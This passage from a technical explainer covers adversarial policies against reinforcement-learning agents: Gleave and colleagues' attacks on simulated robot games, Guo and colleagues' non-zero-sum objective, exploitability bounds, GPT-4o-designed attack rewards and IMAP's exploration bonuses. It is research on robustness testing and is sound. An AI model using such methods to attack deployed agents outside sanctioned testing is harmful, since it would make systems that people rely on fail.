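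Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker with PPO, starting from a randomly initialised network. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. They trained five attackers per victim from different random seeds, then tested the best one over 1,000 games. For comparison, they ran the victims against their normal self-play opponents, an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move.

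The table gives the opponent's win rates. The rates for normal and adversarial opponents are against the median victim in each game and come from a talk by Gleave and colleagues.

| Game | Best normal opponent | Adversarial policy | Random or motionless opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% | up to 30–50% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% | under 1% |

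In You Shall Not Pass, the runner falls over even though the adversary on the ground never touches it. The adversarial goalie also falls down and doesn't try to block the ball, yet the kicker often fails to kick it and sometimes falls too.

A sumo wrestler that lies down loses at once, so in Sumo Humans the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position at the centre of the arena. One of the three victims fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The adversary did worse against the other two than the best normal opponent did, winning only 45% of its games against one of them. Kneeling works partly because Gleave and colleagues changed the rules so that a wrestler that falls before its opponent has touched it loses, rather than getting a draw as in the original game.

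The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants. In the two games with unequal roles, Gleave and colleagues also focused on attackers in the easier role, goalie or blocker, which wins by default when the victim malfunctions. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Gleave said that early experiments with an adversarial kicker had gone less well and that the team had not tried again after improving its method. Gleave suspected that an effective adversarial kicker exists but is harder to train, because it must make the goalie fail and then get up and kick the ball.

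### Why a robot lying on the ground can win

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary wins through what the runner sees, rather than by getting in its way. Gleave and colleagues tested this by blindfolding the victims. They replaced the part of the observation that shows the opponent's joints with fixed values from a typical starting position, and left the victim's network unchanged. The blindfolded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, up from 14%. Against a normal blocker, the blindfold hurt the runner, and the blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%.

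The same explanation doesn't clearly hold for wrestling. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test in Sumo Humans with an adversary trained by AP-MARL, blindfolding the victim cut its win rate from 34% to 12%, and most of the lost wins became draws. A wrestler that cannot see its opponent has trouble attacking it, so the blindfold makes it harder for the victim to win even as it removes any confusion from seeing the adversary.

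The victims probably do not fail against every opponent unlike those they met in training. Random and motionless opponents look nothing like a trained blocker, yet they won less than 1% of their games in You Shall Not Pass. In Kick and Defend, however, such opponents won up to half their games against some victims. Kickers can apparently miss even when the opponent does little to stop them, so these misses may account for part of the adversary's 93% win rate there.

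The victim's network responds unusually to the adversary. Gleave and colleagues recorded its activations, the 128 numbers that its two hidden layers output at each time step. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to activations from games against one normal opponent. They used 20 clusters, then estimated how likely the activations from other games were under the model. Activations from games against the adversary were the least likely. In a two-dimensional plot, they were also more widely scattered than those from games against the random opponent.

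This analysis is weaker evidence than the blindfold test. According to the paper, the victim's activations were only slightly more likely against the random opponent than against the adversary, yet the random opponent almost never won outside Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans, even unfamiliar normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as the random opponent did. Unusual activations are therefore not enough for the attack to succeed, though they may be necessary.

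Gleave guessed at a mechanism when talking to Filan, though nobody has confirmed it for these victims. During self-play, a kicker may learn to adjust its step using any feature that predicts what the goalie will do, such as the direction in which the goalie is leaning. A goalie on the ground with its limbs in extreme positions could push that feature far beyond its normal range, making the kicker adjust so much that it loses its balance.

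Gleave and colleagues also asked whether victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of their input, as some work on image classifiers suggests. The opponent's joint positions make up 24 numbers in a humanoid wrestler's observation and 15 in an ant's. The attack worked much better on the humanoids, which fits the hypothesis. However, humanoids also fall more easily, because they have to balance constantly, while an ant has four legs and a low centre of mass and stays up under almost any steady command. Filan suggested separating the two effects by having an ant attack a humanoid, but Gleave's team had only used pre-trained victims, none of which had played such a match.

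Filan also questioned how far this attack differs from an observation attack. The victim's input includes a list of the opponent's joint positions, so an adversary that chooses its pose comes close to setting those numbers directly. Gleave replied that the simulator restricts the choice, since limbs cannot pass through each other, joints have a limited range, and the adversary must not break the rules of the game. Even with these restrictions, the link between the adversary's actions and the victim's observations is unusually direct. Gleave and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with having tested only one set of environments and only victims trained by self-play.

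### What the attack says about self-play

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary beats the ordinary runner, the ordinary runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the blindfolded runner, and the blindfolded runner beats the adversary. The game is therefore non-transitive, like rock-paper-scissors, and no ranking by strength fits all four results. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, calls this surprising because the real sports behind these games are roughly transitive. For example, professional footballers reliably beat amateurs.

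Non-transitivity is a problem for self-play because convergence proofs generally assume that a policy that beats its current partner is also stronger against other opponents. When this assumption fails, an agent can learn to beat its current partner while getting worse against an opponent it never meets.

The ideal result of self-play is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. The runner and the normal blocker were not at a Nash equilibrium, because the blocker could raise its win rate from 47% to 86% by switching to the adversarial policy. They may still have been at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps. Gleave told Filan that the team had also started the attack from a normal opponent instead of a random network, but further training did not improve that opponent, even though it already won many of its games. PPO changes a policy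 gradually, and the policies between a competent blocker and a robot lying on the ground are probably worse than either.

A random starting point avoids this problem. The attacker also trains against one frozen victim for long enough to approach a best response to it. In self-play both players keep changing, so neither spends long exploiting any one weakness in the other. They can also share a weakness that self-play doesn't push either of them to fix.

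### Games that are not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, an attacker that maximises its own reward also minimises the victim's. Guo and colleagues pointed out that game developers rarely use zero-sum rewards. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker that stops the runner gets 1,000 points if it is still standing at the end and 0 if it has fallen, while the runner loses 1,000 either way. In the sumo games, both players lose 1,000 for a draw. StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies, is further from zero-sum because an attacker also earns rewards during play for collecting resources, which need not harm the victim.

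Their method maximises the difference between the two players' expected returns:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \left(V^{\alpha}_{\pi_\theta}(s) - V^{\nu}_{\pi_\theta}(s)\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the adversary's policy, $V^\alpha$ is the adversary's value and $V^\nu$ is the victim's. Because the victim is frozen, both values depend only on the adversary's policy. The attacker can therefore estimate both from its own observations, using one network trained on its own rewards and another trained on the victim's. The second network is the reason the method needs access to the victim's reward.

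To improve the policy, the attacker has to know how a change in its own behaviour will affect the victim's value. Guo and colleagues proved that if the adversary switches from policy $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the victim's value changes by

$$V^{\nu}_{\pi'}(s) - V^{\nu}_{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A^{\nu}_{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The victim's advantage, $A^\nu_\pi(s,a)$, is how much better or worse off the victim is when the adversary takes action $a$ than it would be on average under the old adversary. The expectation is over games played with the new policy, and the attacker has not yet played any. Guo and colleagues therefore use states visited under the old policy and bound the resulting error by a constant times the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. An update that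 improves the estimate by more than the error bound is certain to widen the true gap between the players, which the paper calls the "monotonic" property.

The algorithm they actually run replaces the error bound with PPO's clipping. With $\rho_t$ again the ratio of new to old action probabilities, it maximises

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A^{\alpha}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t)A^{\alpha}_t\right) - \min\left(\rho_t A^{\nu}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t)A^{\nu}_t\right)\right],$$

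where the clip keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. The proof does not cover this version. The second term also lacks the caution of ordinary PPO, because of the minus sign in front of it. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action has a victim advantage of −1, and the new policy makes it 1.5 times as likely. The minimum of −1.5 and −1.2 is −1.5, so the term adds 1.5 to the objective. Ordinary PPO would have stopped the credit at 1.2. The clipping therefore fails to limit large steps towards actions that hurt the victim.

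The method still works well in practice. Guo and colleagues ran it and AP-MARL six times each on the four robot games and StarCraft II. On average, its win rate was 8 percentage points higher than AP-MARL's in Kick and Defend, 15 in Sumo Humans and 24 in You Shall Not Pass. In StarCraft II its win rate reached 98%, against 31% for AP-MARL. The StarCraft victim, which Guo and colleagues had trained themselves on a small practice map, won more than 94% of its games against the built-in bots but was far from professional level.

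The StarCraft gap reflects the reward more than the algorithm. Guo and colleagues also ran a zero-sum version of the game, without intermediate rewards, in which each agent learned only from winning, drawing or losing. Both methods then won about 98% of their games. Gleave and colleagues had trained their own attackers on this kind of outcome reward, so the 31% reflects a handicap the original attack did not have, which was being rewarded for gathering resources. Guo and colleagues' method did learn faster when it saw both players' intermediate rewards, converging after about 0.8 million iterations instead of 1.6 million. A black-box attacker doesn't see those rewards, so the zero-sum result is the relevant one, and it is encouraging.

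A comment printed in the paper's supplement suggests training the attacker only to minimise the victim's reward, as a fairer comparison. Guo and colleagues also tried this. In the sumo games, this attacker reduced the victim's wins about as much as their full method did, but in StarCraft II it never won or drew a game. The players start in opposite corners of a large map, and the victim has an army by the time an attacker without an economy finds it.

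The effect of the difference objective is clearest in Sumo Ants. The new attacker won almost no games there, but it avoided defeat in 88% of them by jumping out of the arena. Under the original rules, which Guo and colleagues kept, the game is a draw if a player falls off before touching its opponent. An attacker that maximises only its own reward gains nothing from forcing a draw, because it loses 1,000 points for either a draw or a defeat. But the victim also loses 1,000 points in a draw, whereas it earns 1,000 for a win. For an attacker that maximises the difference between its reward and the victim's, a draw is therefore 2,000 points better than a defeat. Blindfolding the victim had no effect on this attack.

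A trick that depends on the rules also works against other victims. Against an agent it had not trained on, the ant attacker avoided defeat in 88% of games, about as often as against its own victim, whereas the figure for the blocker in You Shall Not Pass fell from 89% to 60%. In StarCraft II, the attacker seems to have become a good player, since even a blindfolded victim lost 76% of its games to it. An adversarial policy can win by confusing its victim, by exploiting a rule or by playing well, and the win rate alone is not enough to determine which.

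Win rates also vary a great deal between papers, so attacks can only be compared safely within a single experiment. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports 51% for AP-MARL in You Shall Not Pass and 74% for Guo and colleagues' method. Both figures are close to the earlier comparison, but AP-MARL's is far below the original 86%. One reason is that Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five attackers, while Guo and colleagues averaged over six runs. In games with several victims, Guo and colleagues also chose the one that held up best against AP-MARL.

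Jiang and colleagues improved on both methods by designing a better reward. They had the language model GPT-4o write four candidate reward functions for each game. They briefly trained an attacker on each with PPO, and GPT-4o used the training statistics to pick the best and write four more. After four rounds, the reward for Sumo Humans included terms for the attacker's posture, its control of the ring and how unstable the victim was. Attackers trained on these rewards won 80% of games in You Shall Not Pass, 87% in Kick and Defend and 60% in Sumo Humans. Training them required no copy of the victim's policy, though the attackers saw the victim's observations. A second stage raised the three rates by 4 or 5 points, but it trains a copy of the victim's policy and identifies critical moments by replacing the victim's actions with random ones.

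AP-MARL and Guo et al.'s method both attack a single agent in a competitive game. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes this restriction.

### What a successful attack proves, and a failed one does not

Game theorists measure how badly a policy can lose by its exploitability. Let $v(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$ be the victim's expected result against an opponent $\pi_\alpha$, and let $v^*$ be the value of the game, the result the victim's side can guarantee with optimal play. The opponent that makes $v$ as low as possible is the best response to the victim. The victim's exploitability is the gap between $v^*$ and its result against that opponent. A trained attacker $\hat{\pi}_\alpha$ can at most equal the best response, so

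$$v^* - \min_{\pi_\alpha} v(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)\ \geq\ v^* - v(\pi_\nu, \hat{\pi}_\alpha).$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound that anyone can measure by playing games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed using this bound, averaged over the two players, to evaluate game-playing agents, because computing the exact best response is infeasible in a game as large as Go.

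Any opponent gives a valid bound on the victim's worst-case performance, even one not trained as an attacker. In Sumo Humans the players have equal roles, so an optimal wrestler would at least break even. The median victim lost 71% of its games to a normal opponent, so its exploitability is at least 21 percentage points. The adversary won only 63%, so testing against it alone would have underestimated the victim's exploitability. In You Shall Not Pass the roles differ and $v^*$ is unknown, so the attack shows only that the runner's worst-case win rate is at most 14%.

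The inequality gives no upper limit on exploitability. To prove that a victim has no weakness, a tester would have to rule out every possible opponent. If an attacker's training fails, the victim may be strong, or the attacker may have had the wrong reward, too little training or an unlucky start. The StarCraft victim looked fairly safe against an attacker that won 31% of its games, but it lost almost every game when the same algorithm was trained with a different reward.

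Timbers and colleagues measured how much of a policy's exploitability a trained attacker can miss, using policies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. Their attacker combined reinforcement learning with a search over future moves. The search could use the victim's policy, so this attacker had more access than the black-box attackers described so far. In Leduc poker, a very small card game, it found 86% of the exploitability of a player that acts at random. In a simplified form of Texas hold'em, it found only 69% of the exploitability of a very simple player that always calls.

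They then attacked their own versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go. The Go agent won every game against two established Go programs, but the attacker learned to beat it by exploiting the scoring. The attacker kept playing until the board was nearly full, and then both players passed. The victim predicted with high confidence that it had won, but the computer scoring rules counted stones that human players would have removed as dead, so the attacker won on points. When the victim had more time to search, the attacker took longer to find the exploit but still found it.

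In chess, the attacker beat an early version of the agent but failed against versions with at least twice as much training. Those versions were beatable, since even with search the fully trained agent could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues believe the attacker failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from, like SA-RL against a victim that succeeds in every episode.

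## How intrinsic motivation guides the search for weaknesses

An attacker trained with PPO alone has to wait until the victim first fails by chance. IMAP adds an intrinsic bonus, a reward for exploring, which is meant to shorten this wait because the attacker earns it whether or not the victim fails.

### Why random noise is a poor search

SA-RL and AP-MARL add fresh Gaussian noise to the adversary's output at every time step, so a push in one direction tends to cancel out within a few steps. This makes it hard to discover weaknesses that take a sustained push to exploit. Suppose a walking robot falls only if its tilt sensor reads too high for 30 steps in a row. An untrained adversary raises the reading at about half of the steps, so a given stretch of 30 steps makes the robot fall with probability $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion. In 5 million time steps, the budget Zheng and colleagues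 allowed in their sparse-reward tests, the chance of even one fall is less than half a percent.

Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) tested PPO on a puzzle of this kind in *PC-PG*. The agent's first action takes it into one of two chains. At each level of a chain, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end it cannot leave, so random play reaches the end of a chain of length $H$ with probability $10^{-H}$. In 20 runs at each length, PPO always solved the puzzle at length 2 and never at lengths 5, 10 or 15. The puzzle also hindered PPO by giving a small penalty for every correct move, which taught it to head for a dead end.

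The same difficulty appears in searches for failures in self-driving cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) looked for crashes between a simulated car and a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The search algorithm controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian. PPO found crashes quickly in an easy scenario, where its reward included the distance between the car and the pedestrian. When the pedestrian started further back and the distance reward was removed, PPO found no crash in 100 rounds of training, although a tree search did. In a third scenario with twice as many time steps, only Go-Explore found a crash. Go-Explore stores the points it has reached and returns to them to search further. PPO's reward again discouraged it from finding crashes, because the reward favoured likely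 actions and a crash required unlikely ones. An attacker that receives only the success signal doesn't have this conflict in its reward.

### The objective

The attacker's policy determines how often play passes through each state. Writing $\pi$ for the attacker's policy, the state distribution is

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

where the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. With a frozen victim, $d_\pi$ changes only when the attacker changes. The attack objective is the negative of the success signal $\hat r^\nu$, averaged over this distribution, and IMAP adds an exploration term $J_I$ to it:

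$$J_{\text{AP}}(\pi) = -\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\hat{r}^{\nu}(s), \qquad J_{\text{IMAP}}(\pi) = J_{\text{AP}}(\pi) + \tau_k\, J_I(d_\pi).$$

The weight $\tau_k$ sets how much exploration counts in training round $k$, and IMAP can adjust it during training. The term $J_I$ may also depend on the state distributions of the attacker's earlier policies. Zheng and colleagues propose four versions of $J_I$ and advise against combining them, because they may give the attacker conflicting objectives.

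One definition of a weakness is a region of the victim's states in which the success signal is small or zero. This is too broad to guide a search, because if the victim scores only on reaching its goal, the signal is zero at every earlier step, even on a perfect run. In practice, the exploration term leads the attacker to new states or new behaviour, and the success signal shows which of them harm the victim.

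### State coverage

The first term is the entropy of the current state distribution:

$$J_{\text{SC}} = -\sum_s d_\pi(s)\ln d_\pi(s).$$

Entropy is 0 if play never leaves one state and $\ln n$ if it spreads evenly over $n$ states. A competent victim normally keeps to a narrow set of states, such as the poses of a steady gait, so an attacker has to drive it out of them to reach a broad range of states. In a navigation task, this would make the victim wander around the whole map instead of heading for its goal.

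However, the attacker may produce variety unrelated to failure. *CIM* (Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022), an earlier paper by three of IMAP's developers, addressed this problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. Because variety in a robot's acceleration doesn't imply variety in its position, *CIM* measured coverage only in task-relevant coordinates. For the Ant, these were forward position and forward speed, instead of all 113 numbers in its state. This method learned five sparse-reward tasks. APT, an earlier method that measures entropy over the full state or a learned summary of it, learned the two tasks with two or three state variables but failed the three with 18 to 376. The methods also combined exploration with the task reward differently, so the choice of coordinates may not explain the whole gap. An attacker could similarly narrow its search, for example to the height of the victim's torso,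 but it would have to guess where the weakness lies.

High entropy can also hide a gap in coverage. *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that entropy is a sum over all possibilities, so a high total guarantees nothing about any one of them. With 1,000 states, spreading visits evenly over 999 and never entering the last one lowers the entropy by only 0.001. If the victim fails only in that last state, the attacker could miss the failure while keeping entropy close to its maximum.

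### Policy coverage

The second term replaces the current distribution with the sum of the distributions of all the attacker's policies so far:

$$\rho(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} d_{\pi_i}(s), \qquad J_{\text{PC}} = -\sum_s \rho(s)\ln\rho(s).$$

An attacker improves this term by visiting states that its policies have rarely visited. States on the victim's normal route fill the history early in training, so the attacker gains most by pushing the victim off that route.

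The formula only makes sense if the sum includes the policy in training, because nothing the attacker does now could change a sum over past policies alone. IMAP's algorithm is consistent with this reading, since it adds the newest batch of play to the history before computing the bonus. $\rho$ also adds up to $k$ instead of 1, so $J_{\text{PC}}$ is not strictly an entropy. Dividing $\rho$ by $k$ would fix this, changing the scale of the term but not which distribution maximises it.

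Policy coverage can draw the attacker away from a weakness it has just found. The bonus for returning to the weakness falls with each visit, while the bonus for unvisited states stays high. To keep the attacker exploiting the weakness, the reward for beating the victim has to outweigh the bonus for exploring elsewhere.

### Risk

With the third term, the attacker chooses a state $s^*$ that would be bad for the victim and tries to bring the victim close to it:

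$$J_{\text{R}} = -\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\lVert \Pi_\nu(s) - s^* \rVert.$$

The projection $\Pi_\nu$ picks out the victim's part of the full state. The idea comes from safe reinforcement learning, which penalizes an agent for approaching a dangerous state. By default, $s^*$ is the victim's starting state. For example, a robot that has to run ten metres has not succeeded while it is still at the start.

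This term is a designed reward rather than a reward for novelty, like the distance that Lee and colleagues used to steer a vehicle to the wrong destination, and it is only as good as the choice of $s^*$. The default rewards stalling a walking robot more directly than knocking it over, because the robot starts upright and its posture on the ground is far from its starting one. The term's distance also adds metres, angles and velocities together as if they had the same unit. A language model, which Jiang and colleagues used to write rewards, can take over this guesswork. They needed only 32 calls per task, but their prompts had to describe the task and the environment's variables.

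### Divergence

The fourth term rewards the attacker for acting differently from its own past:

$$J_{\text{D}} = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\ \pi_m(\cdot \mid s)\right).$$

Here $\pi_m$ is a second network, the mimic, with the same architecture as the attacker's policy. IMAP trains it to imitate the attacker's past policies. The mimic learns nothing about how the victim chooses its actions, so IMAP still uses no surrogate model.

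*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this kind of diversity, which concerns the actions taken in a given state, from the search for unfamiliar states. An attacker might collect the bonus by varying its perturbations in ways that the victim ignores, without changing anything in the environment. It can also collect the bonus by exploring less. For example, if both policies are Gaussian with the same average action, halving the attacker's noise raises the divergence from 0 to about 0.32.

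With a single mimic, the bonus can also favour old behaviour over new. Suppose one past policy pushed the victim left (action −1) and another pushed it right (action +1). A Gaussian mimic has only one centre, so its best fit to both policies is centred at 0. The attacker then earns a larger bonus for pushing left again than for doing nothing, which it has never tried.

### Two-player games

When the attacker controls an opponent, the state includes two bodies. IMAP computes the coverage terms separately for each and weighs them with a constant $\xi$ between 0 and 1:

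$$J_{\text{SC-M}} = (1-\xi)\,J_{\text{SC}}(d_\alpha) + \xi\, J_{\text{SC}}(d_\nu),$$

where $d_\alpha$ is the distribution of the attacker's states and $d_\nu$ that of the victim's. Policy coverage has the same two-part form. The attacker can raise the first part on its own, for instance by rolling around on the ground, but it can raise the second only by affecting the victim. The second part seems to matter more, since in You Shall Not Pass IMAP lost its whole advantage over AP-MARL when $\xi$ was 0.

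Covering each body's states separately is easier than covering their combinations, but it leaves gaps. If each robot has ten poses and the two always adopt the same pose, both entropies can be at their maximum even though only 10 of the 100 combinations occur. A weakness that depends on the combination, such as a runner leaning forward as its opponent lifts an arm, could go unnoticed. The risk term depends only on the victim's state and the divergence term only on the attacker's policy, so neither needs a special version.

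### Turning a term into a reward

PPO needs a reward at every time step, but entropy is a property of the whole distribution. To derive per-step rewards from entropy, IMAP uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which maximises a curved function by solving a series of linear problems.

The attack objective is already linear in $d_\pi$. Spending slightly more time in state $s$ changes it in proportion to $-\hat r^\nu(s)$, which is simply the attacker's reward in that state. For a curved term, the algorithm uses the slope at the current distribution as the reward:

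$$r_I(s) = \frac{\partial J_I}{\partial d(s)}.$$

When the distribution changes slightly, $J_I$ changes by approximately the sum of each change multiplied by its slope. A policy that earns more of this reward therefore raises the exploration term. The slopes change with the distribution, so IMAP recomputes them after every batch.

For state coverage the slope is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d(s)}\left(-\sum_{s'} d(s')\ln d(s')\right) = -\ln d(s) - 1.$$

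The intrinsic reward is about 3.6 for a state where the attacker spends 1% of its time, and about −0.3 for one where it spends half. Policy coverage uses the same expression with $\rho(s)$ in place of $d(s)$.

The attacker does not know $d(s)$ and cannot find it by counting, because a robot with continuous joint angles practically never returns to exactly the same state. IMAP instead looks at how far each state is from its neighbours. Take $n$ visited states as points in a space of $m$ dimensions, and let $R_K(s)$ be the distance from $s$ to its $K$-th nearest neighbour. A ball of that radius contains $K$ of the $n$ points and has volume $c_m R_K(s)^m$, where $c_m$ depends only on the number of dimensions. The density is the share of points in the ball divided by its volume:

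$$\hat{d}(s) \approx \frac{K}{n\, c_m R_K(s)^m}.$$

Substituting this into the slope gives

$$-\ln\hat{d}(s) - 1 = m\ln R_K(s) + \ln\frac{n\,c_m}{K} - 1.$$

Everything after the first term is the same for every state in the batch. Without these constants, and with the factor $m$ absorbed into the weight $\tau_k$, the bonuses are

$$r_{\text{SC}}(s) = \ln R_K^{\mathcal{D}}(s), \qquad r_{\text{PC}}(s) = \ln R_K^{\mathcal{B}}(s).$$

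The attacker looks for neighbours in the latest batch $\mathcal{D}$ for state coverage, and in the store of all batches $\mathcal{B}$ for policy coverage. Zheng and colleagues write the density as 1 divided by the distance, which is correct up to a constant only in one dimension. But the logarithm turns the missing exponent $m$ into a constant factor, so this gives the same bonus. They also estimate the new policy's density from the previous policy's play, since the new policy has not played yet. This works as long as PPO changes the policy only a little in each round.

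The logarithm becomes hugely negative when two states almost coincide. The CIM paper therefore uses a steadier version,

$$r(s) = \ln\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} R_i(s)\right),$$

which averages the distances to the $K$ nearest neighbours and never falls below zero. But dropping or adding constants is harmless only if every episode has the same length, and in the walking tasks an episode ends when the robot falls. If the attacker earns a positive bonus at every step, a fall costs it all the bonuses it would have collected later. The risk term has the opposite effect. Its reward is minus a distance, so the attacker can stop the losses by making the robot fall early. This may be part of the reason the risk term does well against robots that lose their balance easily.

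Nearest-neighbour distances are also less informative in many dimensions. The bonus for familiar regions should fade as the history grows and fills them. On a line, ten times as many points reduce the typical distance by 90%. If states filled all 111 dimensions of the Ant's observation, the same increase would reduce it by only 2%. Real gaits occupy a much smaller part of the space, so the true reduction lies between these two figures.

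### An example on a line

Suppose the state is the victim's position on a line, and the attacker uses only the nearest neighbour ($K = 1$). In the latest batch, the victim visited positions 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 5 and 9. In earlier batches, it visited 4.8, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.2.

| Position | Nearest neighbour in latest batch | State-coverage bonus | Nearest neighbour in full history | Policy-coverage bonus |
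|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 away | −2.30 | 0.1 away | −2.30 |
| 5 | 4 away | 1.39 | 0.1 away | −2.30 |
| 9 | 4 away | 1.39 | 3.8 away | 1.34 |

Position 5 is rare in the latest batch, so state coverage rewards the attacker as much for returning there as for reaching position 9, which is new, whereas policy coverage rewards only position 9. If the attacker has already tested the victim thoroughly around position 5, state coverage wastes the attacker's time and may send it back and forth between the same regions.

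But the attacker may have left position 5 before it learned how to exploit the victim there. Going back would then be useful, though policy coverage discourages it. *MADE* (Zhang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a compromise for ordinary exploration. When states can be counted, its bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N B}$, where $N$ is the total number of visits to a state and action, and $B$ is the number of recent visits. A state-action pair with 100 visits scores 0.01 if all of them were recent and 0.1 if only one was. A pair with a single, recent visit scores 1. The agent therefore has some reason to return to neglected places, but less than it has to try new ones.

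### Is the objective concave?

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm is guaranteed to approach the highest value only if the objective is concave. A concave objective has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck. Zheng and colleagues write that IMAP's objective is easily shown to be concave in the state distribution, but this is true of only three of its four terms.

| Term | Reward per step | Concave? |
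|---|---|---|
| State coverage | Log distance to neighbours in the latest batch | Yes |
| Policy coverage | Log distance to neighbours in the full history | Yes, for a fixed set of past policies |
| Risk | Minus the victim's distance from the chosen state | Yes, because it is linear |
| Divergence | Divergence from the mimic in that state | No |

Entropy is concave because its second derivative with respect to $d(s)$ is $-1/d(s)$, which is negative. Policy coverage is also concave because $\rho$ is the current distribution plus a fixed history. The two-player versions are concave because each player's state distribution is a linear function of the joint distribution. The risk term is an average over visited states, so it needs no density estimate.

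The divergence term is not even a function of the state distribution alone, because it also depends on the actions the attacker takes. Let $x(s,a)$ be the share of time that the attacker spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Then $\pi(a \mid s) = x(s,a)/d(s)$, and the term becomes

$$J_{\text{D}} = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\ln\frac{x(s,a)}{d(s)\,\pi_m(a \mid s)}.$$

This is a KL divergence between two quantities that are both linear in $x$, so it is convex, not concave. For example, if there is one state with two actions and the mimic chooses each action half the time, an attacker that always takes the same action has a divergence of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, whichever action it takes. An attacker halfway between these two extremes matches the mimic and has a divergence of 0, whereas a concave function would be at least 0.69 there. The attacker can therefore settle on one kind of deviation and miss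 a better one on the other side. The term may still be useful in practice, but the Frank-Wolfe argument does not support it.

Even for the other three terms, concavity in the distribution is little help in predicting how training will go. PPO changes the distribution only indirectly, by adjusting the weights of a network that chooses actions. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) proved that entropy is not concave in the policy. In its six-state example, averaging two policies gives a policy whose entropy is lower than the average of their entropies.

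### What the original guarantees cover

The state coverage objective comes from a 2018 paper by Hazan and colleagues on what an agent should learn when it has no reward. In each round, their algorithm estimates the state distribution, uses the gradient of its entropy to define a reward, trains a new policy on that reward, and adds the policy to a mixture. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a policy from the mixture at random and follows it until the episode ends.

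The mixture of policies prevents the search from swinging back and forth. Suppose an environment has two states and the agent spends all its time in the first. The second state then has the higher reward, so the best new policy spends all its time there, which gives the first state the higher reward again. Adding each new policy to the mixture with a small weight brings the average close to an equal split between the two states. IMAP keeps only its latest policy and relies on PPO's small steps to prevent such swings.

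The proof guarantees a mixture with nearly maximal entropy under two main conditions. The algorithm must come close to the best policy for each reward it sets, and it must estimate every state's probability accurately. PPO and nearest neighbours guarantee neither. Hazan and colleagues also had to smooth the entropy, because its slope becomes infinite at states with no visits, and this smoothing makes the required number of rounds grow with the number of states. With 1,000 states, their formula gives about 260 million rounds to come within 0.1 of the maximum, and each round involves solving a full reinforcement learning problem. This is a worst-case figure, but it shows that the theorem guarantees little for a robot with continuous states. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) derives a faster rate for $N$ agents exploring in parallel, with a gain that scales with $N$, under the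 same assumptions about planning and estimation.

Policy coverage comes from PC-PG, whose guarantee is closer to what an attacker wants because it concerns reward as well as coverage. Agarwal and colleagues proved that PC-PG finds a nearly optimal policy with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas policy-gradient methods that do not explore can need exponentially many. Zheng and colleagues cite this result as a reason to expect their policy-coverage attack to be efficient.

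IMAP leaves out a part of PC-PG that the proof of PC-PG's polynomial guarantee relies on. PC-PG keeps all its old policies. It runs one of them for a random number of steps, then trains the new policy from the state it reaches. This lets the agent start at the edge of what it has explored instead of finding its way back each time. IMAP stores the states its old policies visited but doesn't use those policies to return to them. PC-PG also computes its bonus differently, and its guarantee applies to finite environments or ones whose dynamics are linear in known features. A black-box attacker could add the restarts without further access to the victim by letting an old adversary play the first part of a game before the new one takes over.

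IMAP's objective has the same general form as MADE's, a reward plus a weighted term that depends on current and past visits. Zhang and colleagues proved that MADE converges, but their proof again applies to a mixture of policies and assumes an almost perfect planner.

No such theory existed for divergence. *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) added a measure of distance from earlier policies to the training loss and reported better performance in most of its test environments, including some with sparse or misleading rewards. This is a good reason to try the idea in an attack, although those agents were learning to do a task rather than to make another agent fail at one.

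### Curiosity from prediction errors

Another way to recognise unfamiliar states is to train a network to predict something and use its prediction error as the bonus. The error is usually low on states the network has often been trained on and high elsewhere. In the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), the network predicts the features of the next state from the current state and action. In random network distillation (RND), it predicts the output of a second network with fixed random weights. Neither method needs to store every past state and search for neighbours, which helps considerably when the history is long or the states are images.

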